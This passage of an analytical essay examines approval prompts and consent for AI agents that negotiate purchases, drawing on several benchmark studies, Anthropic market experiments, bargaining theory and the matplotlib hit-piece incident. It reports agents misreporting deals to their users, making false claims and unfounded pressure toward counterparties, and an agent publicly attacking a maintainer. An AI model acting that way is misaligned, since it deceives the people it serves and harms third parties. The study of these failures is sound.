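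The researchers had rated another task, checking a final assignment before submission, as having higher stakes. The students' wish for approval on that task was only 2.40, presumably because the agent identified the right file but did not submit it. The email differed in several ways, including that it went to another person and couldn't be taken back, so the study can't show which difference mattered most. Students also rated the email as less successful than the other tasks, which may partly explain their lower trust in the agent.

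If users generally feel this way, they want to be asked about actions that other people see, but the models in DelegationBench hardly responded to whether others would see an action. A message to a bicycle seller is more like the professor's email than like the other four tasks.

### Approval rates and habit

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. It had previously reported a rate of 93%. The two figures may come from different groups of users, so they do not establish a trend.

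Neither number proves that people are careless. By default, Claude Code required approval for every file edit and system command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), so most requests were probably harmless. The company's test is more worrying because few testers refused a planted dangerous command.

Many users bypass the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore classify users as permissive when they were only tired.

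Users who approve fewer steps may still be paying close attention. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often. This approach works if the user can see a problem developing and stop it, which is harder when the problem is a single message sent in a second.

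### Fewer prompts or a prompt every time

An approval rule protects the user only if the agent asks and the user then refuses. If the agent asks before a share *a* of harmful actions, and the user refuses a share *c* of the harmful actions shown, the rule stops

*a* × *c*

of them. Asking every time makes *a* equal to 1 but may reduce *c*. In Anthropic's test, *c* fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after fifty or more prompts. If a selective agent could keep attention at the earlier level, it would stop more harm than constant asking as long as it asked before at least 30% of the dangerous actions. Even then, at least 83% would go through, so prompts alone would offer poor protection in either case.

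When agents ask less often, people also have more time to read fuller prompts. Such prompts reduced wrongful approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but few people would spend 39 seconds on each of a hundred requests.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, another had a model review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

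The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but stopped fewer of the seven unrequested actions. The published figures imply that about 60% of these actions went ahead, compared with about 40% when people approved every action and 46% under automatic review. The standing rules did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

The reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working. They then approved most of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The result shows that letting users write the rules is not enough to make them use prompts well. It doesn't show that seeing fewer prompts caused people to approve more, because the three arrangements differed in several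 ways.

Anthropic offers some evidence from real use in favour of automatic review. Among coding sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But a model graded the harm, and users who chose automatic review may have been doing different work. Anthropic says that automatic review does not replace careful human review in high-stakes work.

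Constant asking doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, and code can enforce it. It also respects users who want the final say even when the agent is right, like the student who had asked for the email to go out. It works best for short tasks with a few important actions. In a long session of mostly harmless actions, fewer and more informative prompts are probably better, provided the agent reliably recognizes what to ask about.

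A bicycle negotiation with one seller needs only seven approval prompts, too few for approval fatigue to be a strong objection. An agent that exchanged six messages with each of ten sellers would need 60, enough for fatigue to matter. Refusing a request also may not stop the agent from finding another way to do the same thing, and *Let the Agent Do It?* asks what "deny" means in that case. For example, a user who rejects a threat to post a damaging review might next see a polite hint about one.

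### What the tests leave out about bargaining

DelegationBench includes 27 scenarios about purchasing and 27 about communication, but has no negotiation category, and each scenario proposes only one action. Shimizu and colleagues studied single decisions about fixed-price products and left multi-turn negotiations to future work. The students' email asked a professor for clarification. In Yan's experiment, one category covered everything the agent sent or published, so a standing rule could not have distinguished an offer from a threat.

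In all four studies, the action was also fairly easy to judge from what the person or model could see. A $360 offer is harder to judge, because whether it is wise depends on what the seller and the agent have said so far.

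## Experiments in which agents negotiate, with and without the user's consent

Unlike those tests, other experiments have had agents carry out whole negotiations with each other, some on their own and some with a user who had to consent to the deal. One experiment ran the same negotiations both ways. Agents got better deals when a user was involved, but they also made more false statements to the other side and sometimes misinformed the user whose consent they needed.

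### Bargaining within a budget

In the simplest arrangement, an agent gets a budget and bargains on its own. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate over 50 real products from a list of vehicles, electronic devices and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer was told to get the lowest possible price, accept only deals within the budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary. It could accept, walk away or keep talking for up to 30 rounds, but could not ask the user anything.

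Nine models each played both buyer and seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. For a bicycle that costs a shop $300 and sells for $450, that would be $240 to $540. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, so a careful agent had to walk away.

Buyers went over budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and in 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The rate for o3, the best bargainer of the nine models, was 2.73%. Sellers agreed to prices below their own cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases. No buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price, so the overall rates depend heavily on how many cases had budgets below it.

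A fixed check at payment, like the amount limit in AP2, would catch a buyer that overspends but miss the losses that occurred within the budget. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price that fit. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, with a difference of nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap is probably automatic, because a buyer with little money can only accept a low price. But Shimizu and colleagues found that agents were similarly indifferent to prices below the limit in fixed-price purchases. A $400 limit on the bicycle could therefore cost the user money even if the agent obeys it.

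All nine models are now old, and the two with the worst budget violations, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5, were weak even in mid-2025, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Buyers also lost money while staying within their budgets, and this problem is more likely to persist because it comes from treating a spending limit as a target.

### Anthropic's markets without sign-off

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell real belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system.

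The agents never went back to their users for advice or for approval of a deal. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

The company ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to an actual exchange of goods. Agents in that copy made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. All the agents in that copy and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two copies, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

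For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable because the median price was only $12. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same owner and the same buyer.

The participants did not notice the difference. They later rated each deal's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

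Confirmation prompts would probably do little to protect users from an agent that bargains badly, because a prompt doesn't show how well the agent bargained. The owner of the folding bicycle would have seen "Sell for $38?" with no way of knowing that a better agent could get $65, and would quite possibly have said yes. A prompt would have helped more with another of the week's deals, in which an agent bought its user exactly the snowboard he already owned, because he knew he had one and the agent did not.

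Users would also have learned little about the agents' messages from approving the final deal. One agent, arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologized for a slow reply and blamed a busy move to a new home. No one had moved, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The excuse did no harm, but an agent with the same habit could invent a rival seller in a price negotiation.

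Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard. These agents sold items for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices their users had set, and they paid no less when buying. The participants were also volunteers who worked together and spent money their employer had given them, so they had less reason than strangers would to exploit a weak agent.

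In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* repeated the idea with books, which employees in six offices swapped through their agents. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, and less because they traded badly. The agents might have learned some of what they were missing if they could have asked their users a question partway through.

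### Scoring whether an agent asked when it had to

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which agents can ask for the user's approval. It consists of 1,764 simulated negotiations over such things as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. In each one, the user's instructions set two thresholds, and the agent needs approval for any deal between them. An agent buying a bicycle, for example, might be allowed to accept any price up to $360 by itself, but have to ask about anything between $360 and $400, and never pay more.

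In 28% of the situations, the agent also holds documents that it may share only with the user's approval. In 30%, the user tightens the limit on the third turn. Asking the user takes up one of the agent's ten turns. A fixed program answers for the user and approves any offer within the current limit.

Code checks whether the agent broke the consent rule. An agent breaks it by closing a deal in the "ask me first" range without an approval that covers the deal, or by sharing a protected document without asking. Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, broke the rule in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Advance authorization can go out of date during a negotiation. Of the agreements the models reached after the user had tightened the limit, 13% met only the old limit.

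Liu also checked whether agents stayed within the user's limit and kept the user's secrets. Across all the models, 48% of agreements involved a failure on consent, limits or secrecy, from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. For many models, the most common failure was telling the other side the user's limit. With 16 of the 17 models, the agent revealed the limit more often than it exceeded it.

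In Liu's simulation, a counterparty that learns the user's limit offers exactly that amount and makes no further concessions. A simple rule-based agent normally captured 70% of the available gain for its user, but it captured none when Liu added one sentence stating the limit. Real counterparties are often less ruthless, and Liu describes this loss as a worst case.

The consent rule does not cover threats. In a dispute over a broadband bill, an agent asked for a $165 credit and said its client would be forced to file a formal complaint if the two sides could not agree on at least $145. The company's agent settled at $145. Liu's code counts the disclosure of the $145 limit as a failure. It has no category for the threat to complain, which was lawful and perhaps reasonable. Liu also designed a check for false factual claims to the counterparty, but has not published results from it.

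For one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu added code that blocked binding steps the user had not authorized. This prevented nearly all the unauthorized agreements but not disclosures, because the code did not check the messages. The payment schemes do not prevent disclosures either.

The models in the test were fairly small, and most ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger commercial agents may do better. The simulated user is also unusually hard to mislead, because the program always has access to the counterparty's actual offers. In some runs, the agent asked the user to approve an amount that nobody had proposed. A real user, who has only the agent's account of the negotiation, could miss this.

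### The same negotiation with and without a user

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of user in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. Their test framework, PRESENT, runs the same negotiation with and without a user, so any difference between the two should come from the user's involvement.

The experiments used seven games. Four concern a single sum of money. In three of these, the agents negotiate the price of an unnamed good, a used car or a bicycle, and in the fourth they divide $100. In another game, an engineer and a manager settle an hourly rate and the length of a contract. In the last two, the parties divide camping supplies or a set of books, hats and balls, and each party values the items differently. Each of eight models played each game 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 runs. The same model always played both agents.

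Without a user, the agent finds the user's preferences and constraints in its instructions. With a user, it has to learn them by asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, plays the user, and the counterparty's agent works alone in either case. A run with a user goes like this:

1. The user gives the agent some opening guidance, and the agent may ask questions.
2. The two agents take turns making proposals. On its turn, the user's agent may first consult the user in private.
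3. Once there is a provisional agreement, the user sees its exact terms and consents or refuses. After a refusal, the bargaining continues.

The user reads the private conversation with the agent but never sees what the agents write to each other. If time runs out without a deal, both sides usually get nothing.

In one run of the camping game, the user wanted firewood most and told the agent to give up water first. The agent asked for all the firewood and most of the food, and the counterparty proposed a more even split. The agent described this counteroffer accurately, and the user approved it, then approved the same terms again at the final step. The user scored 21 points and the counterparty 16. Each would have scored 5 without a deal.

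### Better deals for the user

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. Pan and colleagues also tested two less involved users to find out where the gain came from. One gave opening guidance and then left everything to the agent. The other was passive throughout and answered every question with a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you."

| User's role | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterparty |
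|---|---|---|---|
| No user | Baseline | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening guidance only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full involvement | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

There was no gain when the user contributed nothing, and an opening conversation produced about half the gain. The benefit evidently came from what the user told the agent.

The percentages measure changes in payout, not price. Pan and colleagues divided each payout by the highest average that either side earned in that game. In the bicycle game, any price from $650 to $750 leaves both sides better off, and a user raised the payout by 12.4% on this scale. That is roughly $6 to $12, if nearly every run ended in a deal.

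In the games about a single price, every extra dollar for one side comes out of the other's share. The average payout rose by 35.8% in the simplest buying game and 25.9% in the division of $100. It did not change reliably in the two games with several kinds of item, where a good result depends on finding trades that suit both sides. The counterparty never had a user in these comparisons, so the gains may partly cancel out when both sides have users.

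Some of the gain may also come from having a second capable model in the discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model taking advice from a stronger one, improved the most, by 19.0% on average. But GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% when the user was another copy of the same model.

### Firmer bargaining, and preferences presented as limits

Agents with a user held out longer, making an average of 5.0 offers per run, compared with 2.9 for agents without one. In six of the seven games, they also conceded in smaller steps. Their opening offers were more demanding overall, though not in every game.

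The agents also exaggerated how firm their users were, presenting a flexible preference to the counterparty as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of runs with a user and 2.9% of runs without one. One user told the agent to aim for a certain figure but called it "not a hard minimum" and warned against making up a tougher limit. The agent still told the counterparty that the figure was "non-negotiable".

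Pan and colleagues do not count this as misconduct, since negotiators often claim to have no room to move, hoping the other side will concede. But the tactic had almost no relation to how much the agent earned, and it can lose a deal that both sides want. Suppose the bicycle buyer hopes to pay $360 but would go to $400, and the agent tells the seller that $360 is final. A seller who needs at least $370 will walk away. No confirmation prompt will appear, because there is no deal to confirm, and the user may never learn why the seller left.

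### False claims to the other side

Pan and colleagues count three kinds of behaviour toward the counterparty as misaligned: misstating what has happened in the negotiation, pressing for a quick decision without any basis, and bringing in terms that are not up for negotiation. Such behaviour occurred in 2.6% of runs without a user and 5.5% of runs with one.

Most of the increase came from misstatements, which rose from 1.7% to 3.6%. In one, an agent said the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Many of these could be unintentional, since the model now has to keep track of two conversations. The agents also gained nothing measurable from them, which fits error better than deliberate deception.

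Unfounded pressure is harder to excuse, and it rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of runs. In one example, which matches act 4 of the bicycle purchase, the agent said it would turn to other buyers in a game that had none. Such cases are rare, but the researchers had removed instructions from the original games that allowed agents to make such things up. A user who wanted the lowest possible price might put those instructions back.

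Longer negotiations offer more chances for misconduct, but about two thirds of the increase remained after Pan and colleagues adjusted for length. They do not claim to know why, but they cite research suggesting that answering to somebody can change how human representatives bargain and how properly they behave. Language models may not be affected for the same reasons.

Behaviour varied a great deal between models, as the figures for full involvement show.

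| Model | Change in payout | Misconduct toward the user | Misconduct toward the counterparty, without and with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 3.4%, 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 4.9%, 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 0.4%, 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% | 0.9%, 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 1.4%, 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% | 2.8%, 6.6% |
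| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% | 2.9%, 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% | 4.1%, 5.1% |

Haiku accounts for much of the average. Without it, misconduct toward the user falls from 14.3% to 9.2% of runs, and the rise in misconduct toward the counterparty is from 2.5% to 4.4%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the counterparty fared slightly better when a user was present. The effect therefore varies between models, and a developer could presumably train much of it away.

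Pan and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge of what counted as misconduct. They chose it because its labels best matched those of one researcher, who had labelled 229 turns from 20 runs by hand. On a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for single turns and 0.84 for whole runs. Twenty runs are very few for checking behaviour that occurs in one run out of a hundred. The two models with the lowest rates of misconduct toward the user come from the same company as the judge, which may be a coincidence.

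### Consent that rests on the agent's account

Problems between the agent and its own user were more common, occurring in 14.3% of runs. In 13.0% of runs, the agent gave the user an account that contradicted the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In 3.3%, it claimed to have done something it had not done, and in 2.5%, it put unfounded pressure on the user to decide. These percentages overlap because some runs had more than one problem.

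In a game about books, hats and a ball, for example, the other side offered to give the user both hats and keep everything else. The agent reported that the user would get both hats and the ball, and the user told it to accept. The software then attached the true terms to the request for final consent. The agent had already recognized its mistake in its private reasoning, but it told the user that "the system" was asking about a different deal from the one the agent had negotiated.

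The user refused. Showing the exact terms prevented consent to the wrong deal, and AP2's approval screen should give the same protection. But the user still believed the agent's story, and said to go on with "the allocation we agreed to", which the other side had never offered. The user therefore turned down a good offer, worth six points to them, for an imaginary one worth seven.

Even if the agent reports the terms correctly, the user needs to know whether a better deal is available. Suppose the bicycle agent has a provisional deal at $380, which would leave the user $20 better off. If the user refuses, there is a chance *q* that the seller comes down to $350, for a gain of $50. Otherwise the bicycle goes to somebody else. Refusing is better on average when

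50 × *q* > 20

or when *q* is above 40%. The prompt shows the $380 but says nothing about *q*, which the user has to judge from what the agent reports about the seller.

When an agent says the seller won't go any lower, it implies that *q* is close to zero, which makes accepting the sensible choice. In one of the buying games, an agent urged its user to accept for this reason, although the seller had never said so. The user could have checked every figure on the approval screen and still have consented because of a false claim.

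As a remedy, Pan and colleagues tested letting users read the agents' exchange, using four of the eight models. Agents misbehaved toward their users in 13.9% of runs, about as often as before (13.4%). The transcript may still help, because these figures count what agents wrote and not whether users believed it. A user with the transcript can at least catch a false report. But users would have to read it, and Hossain and colleagues' participants approved many forbidden requests even when they had a full log.

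### Taking away the final consent

The same further test included a version in which the user gave guidance and answered questions as usual, but the agent could close the deal without the user's consent. On this smaller set of models and games, payouts rose by 24.0% with full involvement and by 22.5% without the final consent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the user's advice, and the right to refuse added little or nothing.

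When the consent step was removed, misconduct toward the user fell from 13.4% of runs to 4.3%. Pan and colleagues suggest that this step is one of the main points at which the agent reports to the user, so without it the agent has fewer opportunities to report falsely. Users are not necessarily better off, because they can no longer refuse the deal, even though they receive fewer false reports about it.

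Requiring the user's consent at the end of a negotiation did not measurably protect the counterparty, and evidently did not make agents more careful about what they wrote beforehand. Agents misbehaved toward the other side in 5.5% of runs when the user had to consent and in 4.1% when consent was not required, a difference that could be due to chance. In runs without any user, the rate was 1.1%.

The experiment did not include a version in which the user's only role was to consider the final deal and accept or reject it. ChatGPT Wallet and many confirmation prompts work this way, so it remains unclear how such a prompt, used alone, affects an agent's bargaining.

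The users were also simulated, with exact values for every outcome and unlimited patience. The main pattern held when two other models replaced GPT-5.6 Terra in the user's role, but all three are language models. A person might give vaguer guidance, lose interest halfway, or approve the deal without reading it. People can also ask for things that this simulated user did not, including that the agent lie or make a threat. The kinds of misconduct that Pan and colleagues measured did not include threats to harm the other side.

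## Threats and pressure: why approving the final deal is not enough

A user's right to reject a deal affects the negotiation even if the user never exercises it, because the other side considers whether the user is likely to accept. This can get the user a lower price. The right does much less to protect a seller whom the agent threatens, because the threat has already worked by the time the user reviews the deal.

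### How the need for approval changes the price

Much of the theory of ratification comes from the study of diplomacy. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) divides an international negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents accept or reject it, but they can't amend it without reopening the talks. The constituents may be a parliament, a union's members or any group strong enough to block the deal. In the bicycle purchase, the agent negotiates at Level I and the user decides at Level II.

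Putnam calls the set of agreements that one side's constituents would accept that side's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. The bicycle's seller would accept $340 or more, and the user would really pay up to $400. The table shows what happens if the seller knows the highest price the user will accept and the two sides split the difference.

| User rejects anything above | Prices both sides accept | Agreed price | User's gain |
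|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $340 to $400 | $370 | $30 |
| $360 | $340 to $360 | $350 | $50 |
| $330 | None | No deal | $0 |

With a $360 limit, the seller can no longer get $370, and the user gains another $20. With a $330 limit, the user gets nothing, even though any price from $340 to $400 would have suited both sides.

Putnam gives diplomatic examples of both effects. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Before the Falklands War, one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements between Britain and Argentina.

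A user who sets a limit rarely knows the seller's lowest price. Suppose the user thinks any figure from $300 to $400 is equally likely. If *c* is the highest price the user will approve, and the two sides again split the difference, the user's average gain in dollars is

(*c* − 300) − 0.0075 × (*c* − 300)²

The user's average gain is $25 with a limit of $400, $23 with a limit of $330, and about $33 with the best limit, $367. Going slightly below $400 costs the user little, because the deals lost would have brought the user almost no gain. But at the best limit, the chance of a deal falls from 100% to 67% and the seller's average gain falls from $25 to $11, so the seller loses more than the user gains.

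### When a seller believes the limit

A seller has no reason to respect a limit that the user would abandon if pressed. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that negotiators can gain by giving up their freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house. If the board can't meet again for several months and the seller knows this, the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller has already made an equally firm commitment to $19,000.

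A confirmation prompt is a weak commitment because the user is easy to reach. A seller who reads "my user won't approve more than $360" can reply "ask again". Schelling describes a similar weakness when a buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment is stronger when the third party is harder to reach. By the same reasoning, a $360 limit is a stronger commitment if the user signs it and then boards a long flight, where the agent can't ask for a new one.

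The seller also has to know about the limit. The current version of AP2 hides it from the seller until after the price is settled. This protects a user whose limit is the most they would pay, but it hides a firm $360 limit that would help the user if the seller knew about it. The agent can mention the limit in a message, but the seller may not believe it. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents often presented their users' flexible preferences as fixed requirements. If sellers come to expect this, they will probably stop believing honest agents too.

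Two firm limits can also block a deal. If the shop's agent may not go below $370 and the buyer's agent may not go above $360, they can't agree, even though both owners would be happy with $365. Either owner could save the sale by approving an exception, but a seller who knows exceptions are available will ask for one every time.

The need for approval also makes an agent's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a negotiator chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, in which the people the negotiator represents refuse to ratify the deal. Congress once failed to approve a change to customs rules that American negotiators had promised in trade talks. In 1974, it guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements, partly to reassure other countries. A bicycle seller who has lost several sales because users changed their minds may demand a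 deposit or stop answering agents. The seller also can't tell whether the user refused, so an agent could invent a refusal to get a better price.

### Why threats differ from purchases

A purchase needs the agreement of both sides, but a threat takes effect as soon as the seller reads it. Suppose honest bargaining over a bicycle would end at $370. The agent instead writes that its user will post a damaging review unless the price falls, and the seller gives in at $345. The confirmation prompt then asks the user whether to pay $345. The user can see the $25 saving but not the threat that produced it.

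The seller, meanwhile, has lost $25 by agreeing to a price under pressure. The user can refuse to pay, but that doesn't undo the threat. Refusing may even leave the seller worse off, if an honest buyer found another bicycle while the seller was dealing with the agent.

If the seller could otherwise sell the bicycle to someone else for $370, it makes financial sense to give in when

*r* × *L* > 25

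where *r* is the chance that the review will appear after a refusal and *L* is the business the seller would lose because of it, in dollars. If the seller thinks the chance is even, any loss above $50 is enough. A shop that depends on its online rating could easily lose that much.

Threats can also produce deals that honest bargaining could not. If the seller has no other buyer but expects a refusal to cost an average of $20 in lost business, the lowest price the seller will accept drops from $340 to $320. The user who rejects anything above $330 would then get the bicycle. A strict price limit can therefore make a threat the agent's only way to complete the purchase.

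A successful threat never has to be carried out. In Schelling's words, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". A rule that requires approval before the agent posts a review therefore gives the user a say only over threats that fail. Suppose the agent threatens to post a bad review unless the seller lowers the price. If the seller refuses, the agent has to ask the user before posting, but if the seller gives in, the agent has no review to post and never has to ask.

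Schelling also observes that the more certain a threat is to be carried out, the less likely anyone will have to carry it out. An agent that reliably punished refusals with malicious reviews could frighten many sellers while posting very few. Counting those reviews would greatly underestimate how often the agent made threats.

Much of Schelling's essay is about threats that are hard to believe because carrying them out would also hurt the person making them, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents. One solution is to give the decision to an agent who is rewarded for carrying out the threat and isn't hurt by it. A software agent comes close to this, since it can write a bad review in seconds and has no reputation of its own to lose, though its user's reputation might suffer.

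Reputation can also make a threat more believable. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it has to maintain its reputation for later accidents. A company whose agents deal with thousands of shops would be in a similar position. If its agents had punished a few shops, the others would have reason to take the next threat seriously. A user approving a single purchase could not see this pattern.

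Some threats are legitimate, however. A buyer who has paid for a bicycle that never arrives may tell the seller to deliver it or face a disputed charge. Schelling distinguishes saying what one would have reason to do anyway from threatening to do something only because the other side refused. The buyer has good reason to dispute the charge, whereas an agent that has merely failed to get a discount has no such reason to damage the shop's reputation. This difference is a better guide than a message's tone, because people can word extortion politely or make a fair complaint angrily.

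### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its work. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) recounts that an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw proposed a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

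Shambaugh considers the 1,100-word post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, he reports that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity by the agent. He spent hours that day writing a public reply. The agent later published an apology.

The person running the agent then came forward anonymously. In a statement published by The Shamblog, this person denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the person usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported complaints about the post, the person told it to "act more professional" but kept it running.

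This account is unverified. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the person directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The long stretch of activity suggests that software was running the account, but the person could still have sent the agent an instruction during that time.

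If the account is true, the agent brought comments to its user until the user told it to stop. A rule requiring approval before publication would have shown the user the post, but someone who routinely answered "dont ask me" might have approved it without reading it. A payment rule would not have applied, because nobody was buying anything.

The person also shared a file describing the agent's personality. It included instructions not to "stand down" when the agent was right, but also not to be an "asshole". If the file is genuine, a written ban on bad behaviour did not prevent the post.

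The post did its harm immediately, and Shambaugh does not report that the agent first demanded anything in return for staying silent, so it was not strictly a threat. But other maintainers who heard about it might hesitate before rejecting an agent's code, so a published attack can have some of the effect of a threat on people the agent has never contacted.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent that pressured a real software maintainer without being instructed to, although the test conditions partly enabled this.

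### Approving every message

If the agent must ask before it sends any message, the user can stop a threat before the seller reads it. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to work this way. The practical objections are delay, especially in live chat, and fatigue from many prompts.

A more basic objection is that the user may gladly approve the threat. A user who reads "lower the price to $345 or I'll post a bad review" stands to save $25 and may never meet the seller. Approval works well when it protects the person who gives it, but here the user benefits from a threat that harms the seller.

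User approval still has some value here. A user who has approved a threat can't later blame the software, and some people will refuse to approve a threat they would have tolerated if they hadn't seen it. Schelling points out that some threats can't withstand publicity, but showing a message to one user doesn't make it public. A marketplace that kept the messages and penalized users for extortion would give them a stronger reason to refuse.

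### Approving only certain moves

The agent could instead ask the user for approval only before certain kinds of message, such as offers, acceptances, claims about other sellers and statements that the seller will suffer harm. It could then ask the seller about the bicycle's condition without approval. This removes only one of the seven prompts in the bicycle example, but it would remove more in the many negotiations that contain far more questions and small talk. If the user also approves a maximum offer and acceptance price in advance, only the false claim, the threat and the payment still need a prompt.

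Software can check offers entered as numbers, but threats are harder to recognize, and an agent could spread one over several messages. The agent might ask how much the shop depends on its ratings, mention later that its user posts a review of every purchase, and then request a price of $345. Each message looks harmless by itself. Anyone checking for threats would have to read the whole conversation and would still sometimes mistake an innocent question for a threat.

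An accurate prompt about threats could also increase the number of threats that users knowingly make. A prompt such as "Threaten a bad review to save $25?" makes threatening the seller look like an ordinary option, like faster delivery, and some users who would never have thought of it might say yes.

### Banning threats outright

A ban that the user can't lift protects the seller without relying on the user's goodwill. Companies have imposed such limits for other reasons. For example, OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse banking transactions even when users asked for them.

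Users might also benefit from such a ban. Schelling observes that companies gain from the "right" to be sued, because others would hesitate to do business with a company that nobody could hold to its promises. Similarly, sellers might be more willing to deal with an agent if they knew it could not threaten them. They would need a way to check this, such as a marketplace that admitted only agents with the restriction.

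The main difficulty is deciding what to forbid. A ban on every statement that could harm the other side would prevent an agent from warning that its user will dispute the charge for a missing bicycle. It would also have blocked the warning of a formal complaint in the broadband dispute in Liu's experiment. Large companies might then find it easier to ignore customers who use agents. An exception could allow the agent to say that its user will exercise a legal right if the other side has broken an obligation. The agent might misjudge whether an obligation exists, so it makes sense to require the user's approval for these warnings.

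A user who disagreed with a ban on agents making threats could still write to the seller personally. Some threats would then reach sellers, but a person would have written them and could answer for them. A ban also depends on detecting threats, as an approval rule does. If a check misses a veiled threat, it will neither block the threat nor show it to the user.

Limiting what the parties can communicate can make it less important to detect threats. Schelling describes trade negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars. A threat about another tariff has less force because the negotiators have no authority even to consider that tariff. A marketplace could accept offers only as numbers and let buyers choose from a list of questions about the goods, so that nobody could write a threat. But the parties then could not explain a scratch or arrange an unusual delivery, and an agent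 that found the seller's email address could send the threat by email.

For ordinary purchases, a ban on extortionate threats seems better than asking the user to approve them. Approval suits offers and acceptances better, because there the user bears the consequences of a bad decision. Neither rule would work perfectly, but a ban doesn't rely on the user, who profits from the threat, to protect the seller.

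### Surrogate goals and early commitments

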